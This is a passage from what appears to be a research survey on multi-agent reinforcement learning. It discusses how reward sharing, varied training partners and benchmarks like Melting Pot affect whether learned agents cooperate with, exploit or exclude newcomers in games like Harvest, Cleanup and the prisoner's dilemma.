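Insiders that value one another's rewards can also end up worse off than outsiders. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in networks where some belonged to cliques, groups of three agents all linked to one another. Each clique member's total reward was its own reward plus its clique partners' rewards. Agents outside any clique were selfish.

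In both Harvest and Cleanup, clique members collected fewer apples than the outsiders. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, two of the three members cleaned almost full-time and the third harvested, while both outsiders ate without cleaning. The cleaners always came from the clique, but which members cleaned varied between runs. In other networks, agents valued the gains of all their neighbours, or of those who linked them to the network's most central agent. The agents that valued the gains of the most neighbours tended to earn the least, and the central agent, whose gains others valued, earned the most.

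The clique members had a beam that could fine outsiders, but they did not secure the orchard for themselves with it. In Harvest, they reduced their firing sooner than the outsiders did. One member later fired about three times as often as its partners, which Gao and Ventresca interpret as punishing over-harvesters at its own expense. Their measure counts shots, not targets, so it cannot show whether the member was punishing over-harvesters or trying to keep outsiders away. If the member was trying to keep outsiders away, it failed, since they still ended up with more than the clique.

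### Teams among uncertain friends

In these studies, the designer decided who cared about whom and kept it fixed. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed it in every episode. A matrix T determines how agents share rewards. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i's reward gives to what agent j earns, and each row sums to 1. For three agents, the matrix might be

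| | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Agent 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 counts | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 counts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agent 3 counts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 are then partial allies, and agent 3 is on its own. Before each episode, the program randomly divides the agents into groups, draws weights between 0 and 1 within each group, and rescales each row to sum to 1.

Each agent receives its own noisy reading of every weight rather than the true value, and is told how noisy each reading is. One agent may therefore know that two others are allies while another agent has little idea. Baker hypothesized that an agent unsure who its friends are would learn to watch how others behave and respond accordingly.

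He tested the trained agents with sharing and noise switched off, so that each counted only its own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given at the start of this section, selfishly trained agents always defected. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The agents' differing information mattered, because when both received identical noisy readings, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting.

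When three agents took turns playing in pairs, they also learned to judge a partner by how it had treated another agent. Baker held one agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only watched. The agent defected more often if that player had been defecting. This behaviour did not emerge without uncertainty. Each agent's identity was a string of 16 random numbers, redrawn for every episode, so changing identities between episodes did not prevent reputations from forming within an episode.

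Teams emerged in the game Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. If the choice is one-sided, the chooser loses 2 and the agent it chose earns 1. Betrayal can therefore be profitable: if Alice leaves Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she earns 2 from the pairing and 1 from Bob's choice. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted for the whole episode, and they did so more reliably when uncertainty was greater.

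In Harvest and Cleanup, by contrast, uncertainty about the weights was unimportant. Randomly varying how much agents cared about one another led to cooperation with high total rewards in both games, even when agents knew the weights exactly. Baker reports only the group's total reward for these games, so we can't tell whether any agent went without apples.

### What happened to the agent left out?

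In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents cannot all find a partner, so at least one is always left over. That agent earns 0 if it sits out, the same as everyone earned without teams. Over ten rounds, each member of a lasting pair earns 20, so the exclusion gap is 20 even though the outsider has lost nothing. The outsider could still benefit from a rule that made the pairs rotate.

Oasis, a survival game with three agents, is much harsher. Each agent earns 1 for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies, then waits 100 steps to return. Agents can attack one another. Each starts with 20 units of health and loses one per step, and the food supplies 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three.

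After training with random, uncertain reward sharing, two agents often formed a coalition and mostly kept the third from the food. One agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker measured this share within each episode, so it reveals a coalition even if the victim changes between episodes. This is the closest result so far to learned agents coordinating to exclude others, and it came from a method that makes agents value one another's gains.

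Baker treats the coalition as a promising sign of team formation, and on average agents died less often and earned more than selfishly trained ones. But deaths were spread fairly evenly among the selfishly trained agents. If one agent's share of deaths rises from a third to 90%, that agent dies more often unless total deaths fall by about 63%. Baker reports no separate return for the excluded agent. The rules imply that an agent that never ate would survive for about 20 steps at a time and die about eight times in 1,000 steps, for a return of roughly −670, compared with 1,000 for an insider that never died.

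Scarcity explains why some agent had to go hungry, but not why it was the same agent throughout an episode. The training may help explain that. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a loner, or three loners. Baker chose uniformly among the possible group sizes, so in about a third of training episodes two agents shared rewards with each other but not with the third. In Prisoner's Buddy, dividing agents into separate groups also produced more stable teams than letting every agent share with every other to random degrees.

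Baker separately trained agents in fixed teams of two and one. The pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than the agents with random sharing did. The coalition was therefore even stronger when agents permanently valued only their own team's gains.

### Playing without the added reward

McKee and colleagues do not report removing the penalty and continuing training. If they had done this with the altruists, the ones that worked for others would have gained by eating more themselves, and the division of roles would probably have broken down.

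Baker removed the reward sharing only for testing, when the agents were no longer learning. The test also resembled some of the training, because agents sometimes had nobody to share with. For three agents, this happened in about a third of training episodes. The results show that reciprocity and teams can carry over to an episode without reward sharing. Baker doesn't report whether they would survive further training on such episodes alone.

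There is reason to expect the Oasis coalition to last, because it can benefit even selfish agents. Two agents that control the food stay alive, and each benefits from the other's help in keeping the third away. Agents trained selfishly from the start failed to find this arrangement. Random concern for one another seems to have helped agents discover it, and it would still benefit them if that concern were later removed.

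## Does training with varied partners make agents treat strangers fairly?

An agent may shut strangers out because it has never learned what they could offer. For example, some of the agents that traded around a campfire didn't trade when their usual partner was away. Training with more varied partners might correct this mistake. But it leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, so it is less likely to help when agents exclude strangers because doing so gets them more apples.

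### How partners can differ

When training partners differ in colour, the agent learns to discriminate if colour is correlated with conduct, as in the biased Boat Race communities. If the two are independent, the effect is like shuffling, and the agent learns that colour doesn't predict conduct.

Training partners can also differ in strategy, which includes both their default behavior and how they respond to others. One partner may always share, while another shares until someone exploits it. Partners can differ in skill too. In a method called fictitious co-play, a designer saves copies of a partner at several stages of its training, so that a learner meets beginners as well as experts.

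Designers can also get varied strategies by giving the partners different preferences, such as different social value orientations, and letting each learn its own behaviour. Partners with different preferences may still learn to behave alike, so the designer has to check that their behaviour differs.

Finally, partners can differ in whether they are still learning. A frozen partner follows the same policy however badly the agent treats it, while a partner that is still learning may stop cooperating with an agent that exploits it.

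### Training against a frozen population

The usual procedure starts with a population of agents that differ in some way. The designer freezes their policies, then trains a new agent in episodes with partners drawn from this population. Because the partners no longer change, the new agent can approach a best response, the policy that maximizes its own average reward with them. The designer then freezes the new agent and tests it with partners it did not train with. Nothing in the procedure depends on how much reward the partners receive.

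*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure with partners that had different preferences. For each of three two-player games, the researchers trained four bots with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The first gains slightly when its partner loses, the second is selfish, and the other two value their partner's reward more than their own. The bots spent half their episodes with copies of themselves and half with one another. The researchers then froze the bots and trained a selfish learner against them.

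In these games, players walk around collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at the other, the items each holds determine how far it cooperates. A player with three green items and one red one, for example, counts as cooperating with probability 0.75. The payoffs to each player are:

| | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
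|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates, its partner defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It defects, its partner cooperates | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players, so the researchers added a bot with an angle of 90°. Some mushrooms reward only the player that eats them, and others reward only the other players. Eating one kind slightly lowers the eater's reward and can destroy other mushrooms.

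Madhushani and colleagues checked whether the bots behaved differently from one another by comparing the items they carried and the mushrooms they ate. Selfish bots all made similar choices, while the choices of bots with varied SVO angles differed, and those with higher angles were more cooperative.

The researchers then tested the learners with held-out partners from Melting Pot. They rescaled the returns in each test scenario so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table gives the averages.

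| Learner's training partners | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO bots | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| SVO bots at three stages of training | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Selfish bots at three stages of training | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| None (the selfish bots themselves) | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |

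In every game, at least one learner beat the selfish bots, so learning a best response seems to help. But Stag hunt was the only game where the best learner had trained with SVO bots. That learner's lead was 0.02 across three training runs, with no margin of error given, so this is weak evidence. In the mushroom game, meeting partners at different stages of training helped far more than meeting partners with different preferences.

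### When adapting means exploiting

Madhushani and colleagues suggest that learners do better with new partners when they adapt to each one. In Stag Hunt, learners trained with SVO bots tended to cooperate with partners that cooperated and defect against those that defected. In Chicken, they tended to give way to defectors and defect against cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected against everyone.

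The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p, whatever the learner does. The learner can expect:

| | If it cooperates | If it defects | It should cooperate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4p | 2 | p is above 1/2 |
| Chicken | 2 + p | 5p | p is below 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3p | 1 + 4p | never |

The same ability to read a partner therefore leads to fair treatment in one game and exploitation in another. When the learner follows these rules, a partner that always cooperates earns 4 per interaction in Stag hunt but only 2 in Chicken. A partner that always defects earns 5 in Chicken, so a peaceful newcomer would do worse there than an aggressive one. Madhushani and colleagues measured only the learner's earnings, so this exploitation counts as success in their scores.

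The learner in the prisoner's dilemma also never trained with a partner that retaliated. Some SVO bots cooperated and others defected, but none changed its behaviour in response to its partner. Several of the held-out partners did retaliate, including one that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar problem in cooperative games, where an agent trained to respond to a whole population tends to learn one fixed, general-purpose policy. Such an agent may treat all strangers alike, but in the prisoner's dilemma the learner did so by defecting against all of them.

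In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used partners that do respond. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. The partner was another learner in half the episodes and followed a random rule in the rest. Each rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

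The learners came to cooperate with one another. But if they trained only with another learner, or received information identifying their partner at the start of the episode, they ended up defecting. Anonymity helped here because it forced agents to learn from their partner's behaviour.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents in stages and showed that this cooperation did not come from concern for the partner. An agent trained against the random rules learned to infer its partner's rule during an episode and adapt to it. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it towards cooperation while taking a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more.

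Unlike Madhushani and colleagues' scores, these results compare the two players' earnings. They suggest that agents may treat each other well because each can influence the other's behaviour. A newcomer that adapts quickly but hasn't learned to push back is in the same position as the frozen agent. But with only two players, there was no group to exclude anyone from.

### How to tell fairness from exploitation

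You can't tell from an agent's own score whether it is reciprocating or exploiting its partners. For example, two agents could each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with various partners, using the payoffs above. One plays tit-for-tat. The other, the prober, defects in the first round. If its partner also defected in that round, the prober keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in the second round and watches for retaliation. If its partner retaliates, the prober keeps cooperating. If not, it defects for the rest of the episode.

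| Partner | Tit-for-tat agent earns | Its partner earns | Prober earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 48 | 3 |
| Always defects | 9 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The prober averages 29 points across these partners and the tit-for-tat agent averages 23, so a benchmark that scores only the agent would rank the prober first. But the partner that always cooperates earns only 3 points with the prober, compared with 30 with the tit-for-tat agent.

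To tell whether agents are reciprocating or exploiting, an experimenter should therefore vary a stranger's conduct and its ability to retaliate separately, then measure what the stranger earns. At the orchard, the experimenter could send in newcomers that harvest with equal restraint, some with a working beam and some without. If only those with a working beam eat, the guards are responding to the threat of retaliation. If both kinds eat equally well and over-harvesters get less, the guards are responding to conduct.

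The mix of training partners can affect which policy an agent learns. Probing loses the agent 1 point against tit-for-tat but gains it 18 against a partner that always cooperates. If those are the only two kinds of partner, probing raises the agent's average score when more than one in 19 always cooperates. But some of the held-out partners in Madhushani and colleagues' tests never cooperate again after a single defection. Against one of these, a prober that gives up trying to restore cooperation after the third round scores 12 points, which is 18 fewer than if it had cooperated throughout.

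A designer could therefore discourage probing by including at least as many unforgiving partners as defenceless ones. The agent would then cooperate with both, because finding out which is which would lose it too much reward. This protects defenceless strangers only if the agent can't recognise them some other way. If it could see that a newcomer had no beam, it could exploit that newcomer without risk.

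### Do larger populations help?

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents do better after training in larger populations. They used populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and 16 in one of those games. To measure variety, they introduced expected action variation, roughly the probability that two agents drawn at random would choose different actions in the same situation.

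Larger populations were more varied in every game. This helped agents in Overcooked, where two players cook together, and in Capture the Flag, where two teams compete. Their performance rose substantially when the population grew from one agent to two, with smaller gains after that. But population size had no significant effect on reward in HarvestPatch, the game closest to the orchard, or in Traffic Navigation, where players try to reach their destinations without colliding.

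Expected action variation is a poor guide to how a population treats newcomers. Suppose newcomers are present in 2% of situations. Two agents that both fire at every newcomer but act differently in every other situation would score 0.98. Two agents that differ only in whether they fire at newcomers would score 0.02. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can have the same result.

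The HarvestPatch tests offer some evidence about outsiders. In each test, one agent from one population played with five from another, and the lone agent's reward is in effect a newcomer's return. A separate set of experiments varied the number of training maps from one to 10,000, with each agent training only with copies of itself. A lone agent earned the most when it had trained on one map and the other five had trained on 10,000. It earned the least when it had trained on 10,000 maps and the others had trained on one.

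So the residents' training affected what a visitor earned, even though the residents had never trained with varied partners. The results don't show whether residents with broader experience fired at visitors less often or left more apples. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* also studies varied environments.

A 2025 paper suggests that training in many environments may prepare an agent for new partners much better than training with many partners. Its evidence comes only from cooperative games, where agents have no reason to exclude a partner.

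*PopGen* (2026) has the same limitation because it reports team reward, which does not measure whether one player benefits at another's expense. It trained agents with populations designed to differ in meaningful ways. In Overcooked, more varied populations raised the average team reward with partners not seen in training, although the gains levelled off beyond populations of four. Larger populations also raised the reward with the worst partner, whereas agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play received no reward with theirs.

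### Whose score counts?

Melting Pot is the broadest test of how agents behave among strangers, but its main score is the tested agents' own return, and some scenarios reward exploitation. In the game Coins, a player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agapiou and colleagues include a scenario in which the partner takes only coins of its own colour, and the tested agent scores highest by taking every coin it can. In a Cleanup scenario, two tested agents join five residents that clean only when enough others do. The tested agents can help start the cleaning once, then eat apples for the rest of the episode while the residents keep one another cleaning.

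*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* also measured what the strangers earned and how equally they shared it. Strangers usually earned more with agents that had shared their rewards in training than with selfish ones. However, this analysis left out every scenario in which the tested agents outnumbered the strangers, because those had too few strangers to measure. Those are the scenarios where an established majority could shut out a few newcomers.

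In some games, the agents that shared rewards had learned only to cooperate, because their training partners always cooperated too, and defectors in the tests could exploit them. Training with varied partners might correct this weakness, but that would protect the agents themselves, which is different from protecting the strangers they meet.

A high score in such tests is also weak evidence of cooperative ability. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 held-out scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was unnecessary, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games. The analysis relied on the tested agents' own returns, so it doesn't show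 how the strangers fared.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contest for language-model agents, held in 2024. Entrants designed agents without knowing the final scenarios or co-players. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The contest scored the tested agent in scenarios where it could do well only by finding gains for both sides, so it tests cooperation with strangers but leaves out the harder case in which an agent gains by excluding them.

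### Variety that shuts strangers out

One way of creating a varied population can teach agents to sabotage games with strangers. A designer might train each new policy to do well with copies of itself and badly with the policies already in the population, assuming that policies that work badly together must be different. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains that agents trained this way can learn a handshake, a few early moves that reveal whether a partner is familiar. They then cooperate if the handshakes match and sabotage the game if they don't.

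Apart from the handshake, the agents may all play much the same way, so the population looks varied only because its members sabotage one another. The paper's remedy is to mix the two kinds of play so that any situation an agent observes is equally likely to come from either, and the agent can't tell when sabotage would be rewarded. Like masking, this removes the information that separates insiders from strangers.

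A population can also be varied in most respects and still share a convention that keeps newcomers out. Suppose it contains cautious, greedy and generous harvesters, but all of them fire at anyone entering the orchard from outside. A learner that starts inside will find that every partner helps guard the entrances, and one that starts outside will learn to stay away. Adding more agents from the same community won't help, because they follow the same convention. The designer would need to include partners from separately trained communities, some of which let newcomers in.

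Even then, the training population may not include every kind of stranger. If one stranger in ten is of a certain kind, four partners drawn independently have a 66% chance of including none of that kind. With 16 partners, the chance is 19%, and it takes 44 to bring it below 1%. Partners that trained together are not independent, so the real chance of missing an important kind of behaviour may be higher. Adding more existing partners also cannot cover strategies that agents develop only later.

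### Would exclusion return?

Training with varied partners adds no mask or penalty, so an experimenter doesn't have to undo anything before testing the agents. The experimenter can first check whether newcomers held out of training get a fair share of the apples, including newcomers that can't retaliate. If they do, the agents' policy is fair to at least those newcomers. A marker-swap test can then show whether the newcomers' appearance still affects how the agents treat them.

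To test whether the policy would also last, the experimenter could let the agents continue training in a small, fixed group that can profit from guarding the orchard, then measure how soon they start to exclude newcomers. The comparison group should have the same amount of experience with the game but only one set of partners. None of these studies reports such a test.

Training with varied partners seems likely to have a lasting effect when insiders benefit from admitting some newcomers. Suppose an insider loses 4 apples by letting a newcomer in, but gains 7 if that newcomer helps to protect the orchard. An agent that has always fired at newcomers has had no chance to discover this. Varied training could teach it to admit the helpful ones, and it would have no reason to go back to excluding them.

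The agent would still lose 4 apples for each newcomer with nothing to offer. If it can recognise these newcomers, understanding its partners better only helps it exclude them. If it can't, it gains by admitting everyone as long as more than four in seven newcomers are helpful. It would then admit unhelpful newcomers only because it can't distinguish them from helpful ones.
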